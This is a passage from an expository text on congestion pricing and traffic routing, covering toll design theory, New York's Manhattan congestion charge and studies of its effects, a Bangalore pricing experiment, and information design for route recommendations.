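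On some networks, fixed tolls make traffic efficient at every level of demand. On Pigou's roads, a toll of 0.5 on the narrow road is enough. When traffic is light, everyone still takes the narrow road, which is efficient, and when traffic is heavy, the toll limits the flow there to the optimal 0.5. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that such tolls exist on every network whose travel-time functions have the form t + ax^β, with the same power β on all roads. The Bureau of Public Roads formula has this form, with β = 4.

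The tolls in their proof are subsidies. The total time that one more driver adds on such a road is

c(x) + x·c′(x) = t + (β + 1)ax^β

If the agency pays each driver β/(β + 1) of the empty-road time t, the road costs him t/(β + 1) + ax^β, which is 1/(β + 1) of the time he adds to all drivers' total travel time. Drivers who compare routes by their own cost therefore rank them by how much each choice adds to that total, whatever the demand.

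Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the subsidy is 80 per cent of the empty-road time, which no road authority would pay. But drivers' choices depend only on the differences between routes, so the agency can often replace subsidies with tolls. On Pigou's roads, a subsidy of 0.5 on the wide road has the same effect as a toll of 0.5 on the narrow one. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues showed that tolls alone are enough on any network where one-way roads keep drivers from returning to a junction they have passed. Most street grids do not meet this condition. On some networks with loops, every demand-independent scheme must subsidise at least one road. With a single origin and destination, the agency can still choose a scheme that never loses money overall.

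The result depends on the form of the functions. For any other smooth, strictly increasing function c(x) for which x·c(x) is strictly convex, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found a two-road network on which no fixed toll is right at every level of demand. The same happens if two roads have different powers. These tolls also charge drivers when there is nothing to correct. With less than half the usual traffic on Pigou's roads, everyone pays the 0.5 and nobody changes route, so the toll only transfers money from drivers to the agency.

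### Drivers who ignore the toll

A toll that changes with the traffic avoids the problem of unknown demand, but only if all drivers value time alike. Brown and Marden give an example in which such a toll makes traffic worse. Half a unit of traffic starts at an upper origin and can take road 1 or road 2. One unit starts at a lower origin and can take road 2 or road 3. If x is the amount of traffic on a road, road 1 takes 1 + x hours and road 2 takes x hours. Road 3 always takes one hour.

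Without tolls, road 2 carries one unit of traffic, every trip takes an hour, and total travel time is 1.5. At the optimum, all the lower traffic takes road 3, leaving road 2 to the upper traffic, and total travel time falls to 1.25. A toll of x on each of roads 1 and 2 should achieve this.

Now suppose the lower drivers care only about time. They keep using road 2 until it takes as long as road 3. The upper drivers, who do respond to the toll, all move to road 1 and spend 1.5 hours there. Lower drivers take their place on road 2, and total travel time rises to 1.75. The same thing happens to a lesser degree if the lower drivers do respond to money, but much less than the upper drivers.

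Brown and Marden consider an agency that sets each road's toll using only that road's affine travel-time function, when some drivers may ignore tolls. They prove that any such rule that ever changes the traffic raises total travel time on some network. On parallel roads with one origin and one destination, however, there are always rules that change the traffic without raising total travel time. *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (2024), also by Brown and Marden, shows that scaled marginal-cost tolls guarantee significant savings in a simple setting, even when the agency does not know how drivers trade time against money.

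If the agency knows that every driver has at least some minimum sensitivity to tolls, it can also use very high tolls. On a road that takes ax + b to travel when it carries x drivers, it charges a large multiple of ax + b/2, which is half the time that one more driver adds to total travel time. The toll then outweighs a driver's own travel time, so drivers with very different values of time all choose the routes that add least to the total. Higher tolls also make the outcome depend more on refunds.

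### A few drivers instead of a continuum

Tolls are also less reliable when each driver noticeably affects travel times. In this case, even the best tolls that depend only on a road's own travel-time function can leave equilibria far from the optimum (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026, *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*). The marginal-cost toll on a road with x cars becomes (x − 1)(c(x) − c(x − 1)), the delay one car causes the other x − 1.

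This toll may achieve little, as shown by the example of the four drivers who took ten minutes in total instead of four. When x cars use a road whose travel time is x minutes, the toll is x − 1. The driver from U to V, who goes through W, now travels for three minutes and pays a toll of one. On the direct road he would be the third car, so he would travel for three minutes and pay a toll of two. He therefore stays on his current route. For the driver from V to W, time and toll add up to three on either route. By symmetry, the other two drivers can't gain by switching either, so the bad equilibrium is still an equilibrium with the toll.

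Hill and colleagues prove that whenever an equilibrium has the worst possible ratio under a given tolling rule, every driver is indifferent between his present route and his route in the optimal pattern. They conclude that such equilibria are probably rare, and that drivers who choose at random between equally good routes may avoid them. In the untolled version of the example, all four drivers are indifferent in this way. A very small toll on the two free roads back to U would move the drivers who use them onto their direct roads, and the other two drivers would then switch too.

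But the theorem covers only equilibria that reach the exact worst case. With the marginal-cost toll, this equilibrium wastes 60 per cent of travel time but is not fragile, because two of the four drivers would each be a minute worse off on the direct road. Hill and colleagues also computed limits for intermediate cases and found that the more strongly drivers prefer their equilibrium routes, the less time an equilibrium can waste.

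### If the revenue never comes back

Refunds may be impractical, or the charge may take a form that nobody can refund, such as a deliberate delay. Tolls then count as a cost to drivers. By that measure, marginal-cost tolls on affine networks do not help, as Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) showed in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*

With a single origin and destination, a driver's cost under the tolls equals the trip time without tolls for twice as many drivers. If a road takes ax + b with traffic x, his travel time plus the toll is 2ax + b, which is the time the road would take with twice the traffic. Trips never get quicker as demand grows, so the tolls never lower his total cost. On roads A and B, for example, the cost for each of 3,000 drivers with tolls is 40 minutes, which is also the trip time for 6,000 drivers without tolls.

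When travel times rise steeply with traffic, the toll can be worth far more than the time spent driving. If Pigou's narrow road takes x^100 hours, drivers on it arrive in about 36 seconds at the optimum but pay a toll worth more than 59 minutes. Without a refund, everyone's total cost is still an hour, the same as before the toll. Refunding the revenue equally would reduce it to just over three minutes.

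Other tolls can help even if the money is not returned to drivers, as the toll on Braess's link does. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing*, found that on affine networks the best unrefunded tolls reduce drivers' cost no more than the best road closures do. With steeper delay functions, tolls can reduce it much more. On one family of networks with n junctions, no closure helps at all, while tolls cut drivers' cost by a factor of n/2, the largest possible. But finding good unrefunded tolls is as hard as finding the right roads to close. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result much better than charging nothing.

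Charges that vary more freely with traffic do somewhat better. In *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2014) used such charges to bring the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost below 4/3 for parallel affine roads. Their method works without knowing demand, and the bound holds even with the charges counted in full as part of drivers' equilibrium costs.

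### Tolls on only some roads

Few agencies can charge on every road. New York, for example, charges only for entering part of Manhattan. Charging on some roads may be enough. With roads A and B, a toll on A alone produces the optimum. But if the agency can charge only on B, any toll sends more traffic to A, which is already overused, so the best toll is zero.

On a large network, computing the best tolls for a given set of roads is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Efficient methods exist for parallel roads, and Harks, Kleinert and colleagues extended them from affine delay functions to a much wider class in *Computing Network Tolls with Support Constraints*.

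Partial tolls can also protect drivers who would lose under full tolls. The economist Jonathan Hall studied this on highways, where an agency can toll some lanes and leave the rest free. In his model, drivers choose when to travel and which lanes to use. The highway has a bottleneck that lets through a limited number of vehicles per minute, and drivers weigh the wait in the queue against arriving too early or too late.

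Hall (2013), in *Pareto Improvements from Lexus Lanes*, adds that a long queue also reduces the number of vehicles that get through each minute. The queue can block exits for drivers who do not need to pass the bottleneck, and drivers who stop to force their way in at a merge open gaps in the traffic ahead. In the paper's stylised example, a highway that could carry 40 vehicles a minute carries only 32 once the queue is long, so the same traffic takes 25 per cent longer to get through. A toll that varies over the morning can spread out departures and prevent the queue.

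Because the toll lets the road carry more cars per hour, it can make drivers better off even before any of the revenue is spent. The first driver of the morning meets no queue with or without the toll, and the toll at that hour is zero. He gains because the rush hour is shorter and he can leave later. If all drivers are identical, they bear equal costs in equilibrium, so they all gain.

A toll on every lane hurts drivers who value money more than time and cannot change when they travel, because they used to queue for a peak-hour trip and now must pay for it. If some lanes stay free, these drivers can still queue instead of paying, and they also benefit from the shorter rush hour. Hall proves that with two groups of drivers, one rich and one poor, tolling some of the lanes helps everyone as long as some rich drivers travel at the peak.

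In *Can Tolling Help Everyone?* (2021), he estimated the effects from survey and travel-time data for State Route 91 in California. A research brief he wrote for the Cato Institute gives these figures from a 2019 draft:

| | Average gain per road user per year | Largest loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tolls on all lanes | $2,400 | $2,390 |
| Tolls on half the lanes | $1,740 | None |

Tolling half the lanes thus delivers almost three quarters of the gain and harms nobody, even without refunds. Hall extrapolates that tolling half the lanes of all urban highways in the United States would be worth over $30 billion a year, assuming drivers everywhere have the same preferences as those on Route 91.

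The share of lanes that can safely be tolled is less certain than it appears in the table. Hall's 2013 draft, which used the same highway, put it at a quarter, with 43 per cent of the full gain. The result also requires tolls to raise throughput, because otherwise the drivers who leave the tolled lanes crowd the free ones. Cody Cook and Pearl Li, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Low Income Drivers Gain from Congestion Pricing* (2023), also argue that the effect on different drivers depends on their preferences and on how travel times respond to traffic. The post's title indicates that low-income drivers gained.

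## Manhattan's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, drivers have paid $9 to take a car into Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours. New York was the first American city to charge for entering its centre. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) describes the toll as the country's largest direct test of Pigou's tax. The charge is a crude version of that tax because it covers a single zone at a nearly uniform price.

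### What drivers pay

*The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) lists the rates. Peak hours run from 5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and from 9 am to 9 pm at weekends, and at other times the charge for a car is $2.25. The charge for motorcycles is half the car rate, and for trucks and buses it is between $14.40 and $21.60. These charges are daily, but taxis and ride-hailing are charged per trip, at 75 cents and $1.50. Drivers who arrive through certain tolled bridges and tunnels get a partial credit, and low-income residents pay half price after their tenth trip in a month. The car rate will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

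Unlike a marginal-cost toll, the Manhattan charge is the same for someone who parks just inside the boundary as for someone who drives around the zone all day. It is also the same at six in the morning as in the afternoon, when traffic is slowest. Cars that stay inside the zone pay nothing, and neither do cars that pass it on the riverside FDR Drive and West Side Highway.

*For Whom the Bridge Tolls* points out that any such zone charge fails to account for differences in harm between trips that enter the same zone, and that it leaves nearby roads untolled, so some of the traffic can move there.

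Another problem with New York's rates, according to Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), is that they fall much more heavily on private cars than on taxis, ride-hailing and deliveries, although private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. A taxi trip probably delays other drivers about as much as a private car trip, yet the taxi passenger pays a twelfth of the charge.

The toll has so far survived in court. On 13 July 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against two suburban counties that had argued the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*).

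The Trump administration has separately tried to withdraw federal approval. Judge Lewis Liman ruled against it in March 2026, and it appealed in June (Yemi, *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge's 'breathtaking' rebuke*). The appeal was still open on 11 November. On 24 November, Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that a federal judge had rejected the administration's efforts to end the programme. A few days earlier, the administration had offered other cities $100 million in grants for traffic measures that include zone charges (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

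### Faster roads inside and outside the zone

Average speeds in the zone at weekday peak hours rose from 8.2 miles an hour in the months before the toll to 9.7 in the first two months after it. Traffic in most American cities also moved faster in January and February than in the preceding months, so not all of the rise was due to the toll. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) therefore used a synthetic control, combining speeds in other large US cities to predict what speeds in New York would have been without the toll. They counted the difference between actual and predicted speeds as the toll's effect. The method assumes that nothing else changed traffic in New York alone at the same time.

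The speeds come from anonymised Google Maps trips. To study roads outside the zone, Cook and colleagues measured each road's exposure to the toll, defined as the share of its drivers who also passed through the zone on the same trip. They used trips from before the toll so that later route changes would not affect the measure.

| | Increase in average speed |
|---|---|
| Roads in the zone | 11% |
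| Roads outside, 80–100% of drivers bound to or from the zone | 6.4% |
| Highways and main roads outside, 0–20% of drivers bound to or from the zone | 1–1.5% |
| Trips into the zone | 3.7% |
| Trips within the zone | 4% |
| Trips out of the zone | 6.2% |
| Trips wholly outside the zone | 0.4–1.9% |

The most exposed roads include the Lincoln and Holland Tunnels. Traffic on these roads was already faster than in the zone, so a 6.4 per cent increase in speed there adds more miles per hour than the zone's 11 per cent. Inside the zone, speeds rose most in the afternoon, and the worst delays shrank more than typical ones.

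The gain in speed in the zone was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that. Cook and colleagues think that some drivers came back once they learned that the roads had become faster. When a city widens a road, new traffic can use up the whole gain in speed, because driving remains more attractive than before until speeds fall back to the old level. With the toll, a trip at the old speed would cost $9 more than it used to, so fewer people would make it, and speeds therefore settle above the old level.

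Estimates outside the zone also fell as the data grew. The first version of the study, which covered only January and February 2025, put the gain at 16 per cent on the most exposed roads and about 8 per cent on trips into the zone, but both figures later fell by more than half.

### Route choice and the number of trips

The basic model fixes the number of trips, so a toll can only move drivers from one route to another. If that were true of New York, the charge would do little good. People who drive to offices in the zone would pay much the same on every route, because every route crosses the boundary. Drivers who used to cut through Manhattan on their way elsewhere could avoid the toll by going around the zone. Traffic in the zone would fall a little, and traffic around it would rise.

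Opponents predicted this outcome. In a survey of economists before the launch, 90 per cent expected congestion in the zone to fall substantially, but most were unsure whether traffic just outside it would increase.

People made fewer car trips after Manhattan introduced its congestion charge. Futurism's *Changing Lanes*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that about 73,000 fewer vehicles a day used the zone in the first year, a drop of 11 per cent. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* compares emergency calls on either side of 60th Street before and after the toll. It finds that car traffic near the boundary fell by about 21 per cent, with little sign that it moved to adjacent areas, and that ambulance crews' travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds.

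The Regional Plan Association reached the same conclusion with data from the navigation app Waze, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing is Cutting Traffic Jams in New York and New Jersey* (2025). The group found that less time was lost in jams in the Bronx and New Jersey's Bergen County as well as in Manhattan, and attributed this to people taking public transport. This evidence is weaker because the group compared jams before and after the toll without other cities as a control.

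Speeds show only the net effect, so some drivers may well have diverted, but on most roads the loss of zone-bound traffic outweighed any diversion. The Bronx looked like an exception at first, with speeds down by 2.5 per cent in the first two months. Using data up to June 2025, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues found in *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* that speeds had risen there too.

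Stockholm, London, Milan and Singapore all recorded double-digit falls in traffic after introducing zone charges, but these charges can also divert drivers onto other roads. Earlier studies found that traffic in Milan increased on radial roads that drivers could use instead of going downtown, whereas London's charge reduced traffic even on free roads leading to the centre. Whether a charge diverts traffic depends on how many drivers only pass through the zone and how many are going there.

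### How much drivers gain

A drop in travel time overstates the benefit of the toll if people have given up trips they wanted to make. To value their loss directly, a researcher would have to know what each of them did instead and how much worse it was. But a lower bound on drivers' total gain doesn't require this information. If every driver kept making the same trips as before the toll, each would gain the value of the time saved minus the tolls paid. The sum of these gains over all the old trips is a lower bound because drivers change their plans only if they prefer the new plan to paying the toll and driving as before.

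A revised version of the 2025 working paper puts the bound at $14.3 million a week if drivers value their time at $40 an hour. This is before anyone counts the toll revenue or any environmental benefit. The slides on the data up to June 2025 show where the gain arises on an average day, for private cars only:

| | Trips into the zone | Other trips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
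| Time saved, all drivers | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Average toll | $7.90 | None |
| Drivers' gain at $40 an hour | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

Untolled trips outnumber tolled trips by a hundred to one, so the 12 seconds saved on each add up to seven times as many hours as the tolled trips save. Including them turns a loss of $1.7 million into a gain of $1.9 million. An evaluation limited to the zone and the drivers who pay would have found a loss. The August 2026 version also finds that small savings on untolled trips account for most of what drivers gain.

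The slides count only trips made after the toll began, so they leave out the losses of people who stopped driving into the zone. These losses are too small to change the result. By the table's figures, a driver who kept coming would be about $6 worse off per trip, so those who stayed away lost no more than that on average. Even if all 73,000 missing vehicles were private cars, the loss would be at most $440,000 a day.

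A more serious doubt is whether a driver who would pay $40 to save an hour would pay anything to save 12 seconds, which are worth 13 cents at that rate. The finding that drivers as a group break even if they value time at $21 an hour assumes that small savings count in full. The changes in speed behind these savings are also small, often below one per cent, and hard to separate from ordinary variation, so the slides leave out groups of trips whose change in speed could be chance.

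### Incomes and air quality

In the first two months, speeds on trips to the zone rose by 8 to 9 per cent from neighbourhoods in every income quintile. The gains varied more with distance than with income and were largest close to the zone.

Drivers value time differently, so equal gains in speed do not mean equal gains in welfare. The data also describe neighbourhoods rather than individual drivers, and the people who drive to Manhattan from a poor neighbourhood may be among its better-off residents.

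Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine-particle pollution, on spending in shops and restaurants, or on the number of people visiting the zone. The air-quality result is the least certain, because it depends on only about two dozen privately owned sensors in the zone, and the team called its first estimates imprecise. Harvey (2025), in *Congestion pricing is working in New York City*, describes another study that found less air pollution in all five boroughs and across the wider metropolitan area. Cars did burn less fuel per mile as traffic flowed more smoothly. Carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre fell by 2 to 3 per cent in the zone and on the most exposed roads, according to the early estimate.

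### Who loses, before and after the revenue is spent

Before the revenue is spent, the toll is not a Pareto improvement. According to Cook and colleagues, a driver bound for the zone gains only if he values his time at more than $153 an hour, so most people who drive there are worse off. Those whom the toll deters from driving there are also worse off. Drivers elsewhere gain, as do the few zone-bound drivers above that threshold and many taxi passengers. The passengers' average charge in the slides is about a dollar, and they break even at $31 an hour.

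The toll raises enough to compensate the drivers who pay it. They pay about $2.2 million a day and lose about $1.7 million after counting the time they save, so refunding roughly three quarters of the money would cover their loss on average. However, a refund for each entry would cancel the toll. New York instead spends the revenue, which was $500 million in the first year, on subways, buses and commuter trains.

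Spending on public transport could compensate many losers, since some of them now take the train. *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing* (Ren, Ji and Chow, 2025) estimates that for every population group and county to gain, waits for public transport would have to fall by one to two minutes and the region would also need a subsidy of $100 million to $300 million a year. For New Jersey residents, fare discounts costing about $109 million a year would be more efficient.

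These sums are smaller than the revenue, so the toll could pay for an improvement that benefits every group. But the transport authority has promised the money for repairs and upgrades, which may not shorten waits or lower fares. A gain for every group would still not be a strict Pareto improvement, because a night-shift nurse who has to drive can lose even if the average resident of her county gains.

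An experiment with nearly 10,000 Israeli drivers also suggests that the benefit of congestion charging depends on faster traffic, on who can change their travel plans and on what happens to the money. The working paper, by Itai Ater, Brad Ross, Adi Shany and Shoshana Vasserman, combines the drivers' observed responses with a model of the road network. Nordqvist (2026) summarises it in *Travel choices and toll revenue shape the gains from congestion pricing*.

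### Charging 497 commuters in Bangalore

New York's evaluation measures the effect of one charge on a whole city, whereas Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, charged a few individuals to learn how they make decisions. He recruited 497 commuters in Bangalore, India, recorded their trips with a smartphone app and deducted the charges from a prepaid account. These were too few drivers to change the city's traffic, so he used their responses in a model to calculate the effects of charging everyone.

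One treatment charged commuters a flat fee for driving through a circular area on their usual route. Kreindler chose each person's area so that they could choose between a quick route with a fee and a longer free detour. Commuters took the detour 27 percentage points more often while the fee applied. Some of the change persisted after the charges ended, even among people who had used a detour before the experiment.

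The other treatment charged more for leaving at the busiest times. Commuters who travelled before the morning peak left three to four minutes earlier on average, but the estimate for those who travelled after it was too imprecise to interpret. Neither treatment changed the number of trips, but the experiment could not test this properly because Kreindler also charged participants on days when they stayed at home, to stop them from gaming the system.

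He estimated from these choices that commuters valued an hour of travel time at 595 rupees, or $9.20, well above their average hourly wage. They also disliked changing their schedules. They would have given up 534 rupees to avoid arriving an hour early, nearly as much as to avoid an hour in traffic.

Cars in Bangalore average about ten miles an hour during the day, and a trip that takes 40 minutes at seven in the morning takes over an hour at nine. Yet in Kreindler's model the best possible charges on departure times shorten the average trip only from 37.5 minutes to 35. Commuters gain about 9 rupees a trip, even though the model refunds all the revenue and assumes collecting it costs nothing. The loss from badly timed trips is 2.3 per cent of commuters' total costs.

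### How steep the congestion function is

This is in large part because delay in Bangalore rises linearly with traffic density. Kreindler found no sign that it rises faster when roads are very full. The table shows why this matters for a road that takes 10 minutes to drive when empty and 20 minutes at the peak. It compares a delay proportional to traffic with one that rises with the fourth power of traffic, as in the Bureau of Public Roads formula.

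| Minutes | Proportional delay | Fourth-power delay |
|---|---|---|
| Trip time after 5% of peak traffic leaves | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| External delay of a driver at the peak | 10 | 40 |
| External delay of a driver when traffic is 10% lighter | 9 | 26.2 |
| Saving to others if one driver moves to the lighter period | 1 | 13.8 |

On the first road, a driver who leaves a little earlier still delays other drivers almost as much. Bangalore's commuters are willing to shift by only a few minutes, so charges can achieve little on such a road. On the second road, the same small shift saves other drivers 14 times as much time. Kreindler's results are similarly sensitive. When he replaced the straight line with a power of 1.5, the gain from optimal charges became almost five times as large.

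Cook and colleagues found steep congestion functions on several roads into the zone. After the toll began, the number of cars per mile fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose over five miles an hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel. Before the toll, traffic on the bridge was heavy enough that a few more cars would cause a large slowdown. On a nearly empty road, or one already badly jammed, removing even a tenth of the cars may leave speeds unchanged.

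A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If removing 73,000 vehicles a day saves other drivers about 103,000 hours, each vehicle removed saves them about 84 minutes, or 42 minutes per trip if it would have made a trip each way. Kreindler estimates that a seven-kilometre trip at peak hours in Bangalore adds about 15 minutes to other drivers' total travel time. New York's trips may be longer, and the two New York figures come from different sources and periods, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude.

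Besides the difference in steepness, Manhattan's charge removes trips, while Kreindler's main model only moves them to other times of day. When he allowed people to cancel trips or switch to public transport, the gains remained low for plausible responses, which suggests that the straight-line relationship between traffic and delay matters more than this difference. The gains were higher when he let commuters choose between two routes on which each driver delays others by different amounts. This choice creates the kind of inefficiency in Pigou's example, which charges that vary only by time of day cannot correct.

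A low speed also doesn't show that a charge would work well. Both cities are very slow, but partly for reasons unrelated to how many people drive. In the Manhattan zone, average speeds are below 15 miles an hour even at three in the morning. When the toll rises to $12 and then $15, the further gain will depend on which roads are still on the steep part of their curves. The slides indicate that only some are.

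## Signals on an uncertain road: what information alone can do

A navigation service cannot change what a route costs by charging a toll, but it may have information that drivers lack, such as whether an accident has blocked the way ahead. It can change which routes drivers prefer by choosing what to tell them and whom to tell. Economists call this information design.

### A road that may be blocked

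Suppose road A, like Pigou's narrow road, takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Road B takes no time on a clear day and one hour on a blocked day, however many drivers use it. Half of all days are blocked, and each morning only the coordinator knows whether the day is clear or blocked.

If the coordinator tells everyone whether B is blocked, all drivers take B on clear days and the trip takes no time. On blocked days they all take A and need an hour, so the average trip is half an hour. If the coordinator says nothing, B takes half an hour on average, and drivers use A until it takes half an hour too, so the average trip is again half an hour.

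No other public announcement does better. Suppose drivers conclude from an announcement that B is blocked with probability m. B then takes m hours on average, so a share m of the drivers use A, and the expected trip is m hours on either road. An announcement can raise m on some days and lower it on others, but m must average one half over all days, so the average trip is always half an hour.

At the system optimum, everyone takes B on clear days, and drivers split evenly between the two roads on blocked days, as in Pigou's example. The average trip then takes 0.375 hours.

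### Private recommendations

A coordinator can give different drivers different advice through their phones. It recommends A to a share p of drivers on clear days and a share q on blocked days. Drivers know both numbers, but each sees only his own recommendation. The obedience condition requires that following the recommendation be each driver's best choice, given what he can infer from it.

A driver sent to B knows that this happens to a share 1 − p of drivers on clear days and 1 − q on blocked days. Weighting the two kinds of day accordingly, he obeys if B takes no longer than A on average:

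(1 − p)·0 + (1 − q)·1 ≤ (1 − p)·p + (1 − q)·q

This simplifies to (1 − q)² ≤ p(1 − p). For a driver sent to A, the same reasoning gives p² + q² ≤ q.

The optimum, with p = 0 and q = 1/2, fails the first condition. If A is empty on clear days, a driver who ignores the advice to take B loses no time on those days and saves half an hour on blocked ones. The coordinator has to put some traffic on A even when B is clear, so that drivers who ignore the advice lose time on those days.

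The average trip takes ½(p² + q² + 1 − q) hours. At the best scheme the first condition holds with equality, which turns this into

½(1 + p − √(p(1 − p)))

Setting the derivative to zero gives 8p² − 8p + 1 = 0, so p is about 0.146 and q about 0.646. The second condition then holds by a comfortable margin. The average trip takes 0.396 hours, and the recommendations achieve 83 per cent of the possible saving.

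| | Share on A, clear and blocked days | Average hours, clear days | Average hours, blocked days | Average hours, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Silence | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Best recommendations | 0.146 and 0.646 | 0.021 | 0.771 | 0.396 |
| System optimum | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If the coordinator decides at random who gets which advice, every driver's expected trip falls from 0.5 to 0.396 hours, so the scheme is a Pareto improvement in expectation and requires no payments. On a blocked day, though, 35 per cent of drivers spend an hour on B while the others take 39 minutes.

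A coordinator gains nothing by sending messages other than route recommendations. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, prove that for any set of messages there is a set of recommendations that drivers obey and that produces the same traffic. If the coordinator recommends the optimum, for example, a fifth of the drivers told to take B switch to A, and the average trip takes 0.4 hours. Telling those drivers to take A in the first place would produce the same result. This equivalence, known as the revelation principle, is why researchers can concentrate on the obedience condition.

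### Signals need uncertainty

If everyone knows that B takes an hour, the network is the same as Pigou's. The first condition becomes (1 − q)² ≤ 0, which holds only when q = 1. A driver sent to B would know that A was quicker, so drivers obey only a recommendation that they all take A, as they already do.

Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) prove this more generally for games with a convex potential, such as the basic road model. When drivers know the travel-time functions, a coordinator who sends private recommendations can only pick at random among the existing Wardrop equilibria. These all have the same total travel time, so the recommendations cannot reduce it.

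The table shows how the coordinator's influence fades as drivers become surer that B is blocked.

| Chance that B is blocked | Hours with any public announcement | Hours with the best recommendations | Hours at the optimum | Share of the possible saving achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 97% |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.396 | 0.375 | 83% |
| 75% | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 67% |
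| 90% | 0.900 | 0.792 | 0.675 | 48% |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.743 | 18% |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0% |

The time saved is largest, at seven and a half minutes a trip, when B is blocked on three days out of four. Information can do little on roads that are slow in the same way every day, so a coordinator needs tolls or some other measure there.

### When recommendations reach the optimum

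The blocked-road example resembles Das, Kamenica and Mirka's model in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, first presented in 2017). One road gets slower as traffic increases, and the travel time on the other depends on conditions that only the planner sees. They showed that suitable signals can reduce congestion in this setting.

Recommendations can reach the full optimum if both roads slow with traffic and conditions vary enough. Tavafoghi, Shetty and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Information Platforms in Transportation Networks*, give a simple test, which they credit to earlier work by Tavafoghi and Teneketzis. On each of two roads, travel time rises by one unit as the road's share of the traffic goes from zero to one. Let D be the average difference between the two empty-road times, and σ² the variance of that difference. Drivers obey the optimal recommendations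 if and only if

σ² ≥ 2|D| − D²

If the roads are equally good on average, D is zero and the coordinator can always achieve the optimum. The better one road is than the other on average, the more inclined drivers are to take it whatever the coordinator recommends, and the more the coordinator's private knowledge has to matter to get them to take the other.

Ambrogio and colleagues use an example to which this test applies. One road takes 2 units of time plus its share of the traffic. The other takes 1.8 plus its share, plus or minus d with equal chance. The average trip takes 2.4 under both full disclosure and silence, whatever d is. The optimum is 2.395 − d²/8. Here D is 0.2 and the variance is d², so the test requires d to be at least 0.6. At that value, private recommendations reduce the average trip from 2.4 to 2.35, about 2 per cent. At d = 0.8, the largest value in the example, they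 reduce it by 3.5 per cent.

In *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023) found that greater uncertainty makes the optimum both better and easier to reach for two parallel roads with affine travel times.

Ambrogio and colleagues extended the result to larger networks. Their exact condition is a list of inequalities, one for each ordered pair of routes, involving the averages, variances and correlations of travel times on empty routes. It assumes affine travel times, uncertainty only about how long empty roads take, a single origin and destination, and an optimum that uses every route in all conditions. The flows on the roads must also determine the flows on the routes, which rules out any network with more routes than roads, including nearly every street grid. No theoretical result yet establishes whether the optimum can be reached in ordinary cities.

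The equality between full disclosure and silence also depends on travel times rising linearly with traffic. Tavafoghi and colleagues point out that when delay rises more steeply, full disclosure can be worse than silence.

### Informing only some of the drivers

A cruder kind of private signal gives some drivers full information and the rest none. In the first example, informed drivers take B on clear days and A on blocked days. Uninformed drivers split between the two roads so that A takes half an hour on average, the same as B.

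| Share of drivers informed | Hours for an informed driver | Hours for an uninformed driver | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.313 | 0.5 | 0.453 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.438 |
| 75% | 0.438 | 0.5 | 0.453 |
| 100% | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

Average travel time is lowest when half the drivers know the road's condition. But any uninformed driver would save time by becoming informed, and once all drivers are informed, nobody is better off than if no one had been.

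Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, study this problem with several information services of different quality. They prove that the subscribers of one service do better than those of another if and only if the first group is smaller than a threshold size. If drivers can choose their service freely, they all end up with the same expected travel cost.

Incomplete coverage need not hurt a coordinator that chooses its messages well. In the example, up to 14.6 per cent of drivers could go without recommendations. They would always take A, which averages 0.396 hours under the best scheme, against 0.5 for B. The coordinator wants that many drivers on A on clear days anyway, so it can adjust its advice to the others and get the same traffic. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) finds a similar threshold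 for two routes, one of them prone to incidents. The authority in that model wants to keep traffic on one route below a preferred limit, and it gets the best possible result once a large enough share of travellers, though not all, receive its signal.

### Learning of more routes

Navigation apps also show people roads they did not know existed, which can be harmful. On Braess's network, when drivers who did not know about the new link find out about it, every trip becomes longer, including their own.

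Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) named this effect in *Informational Braess' Paradox* and determined where it can occur. In their model, each group of drivers knows only some of the roads and takes the quickest route that uses only those roads. The paradox occurs when learning of more roads makes a group's own trips take longer.

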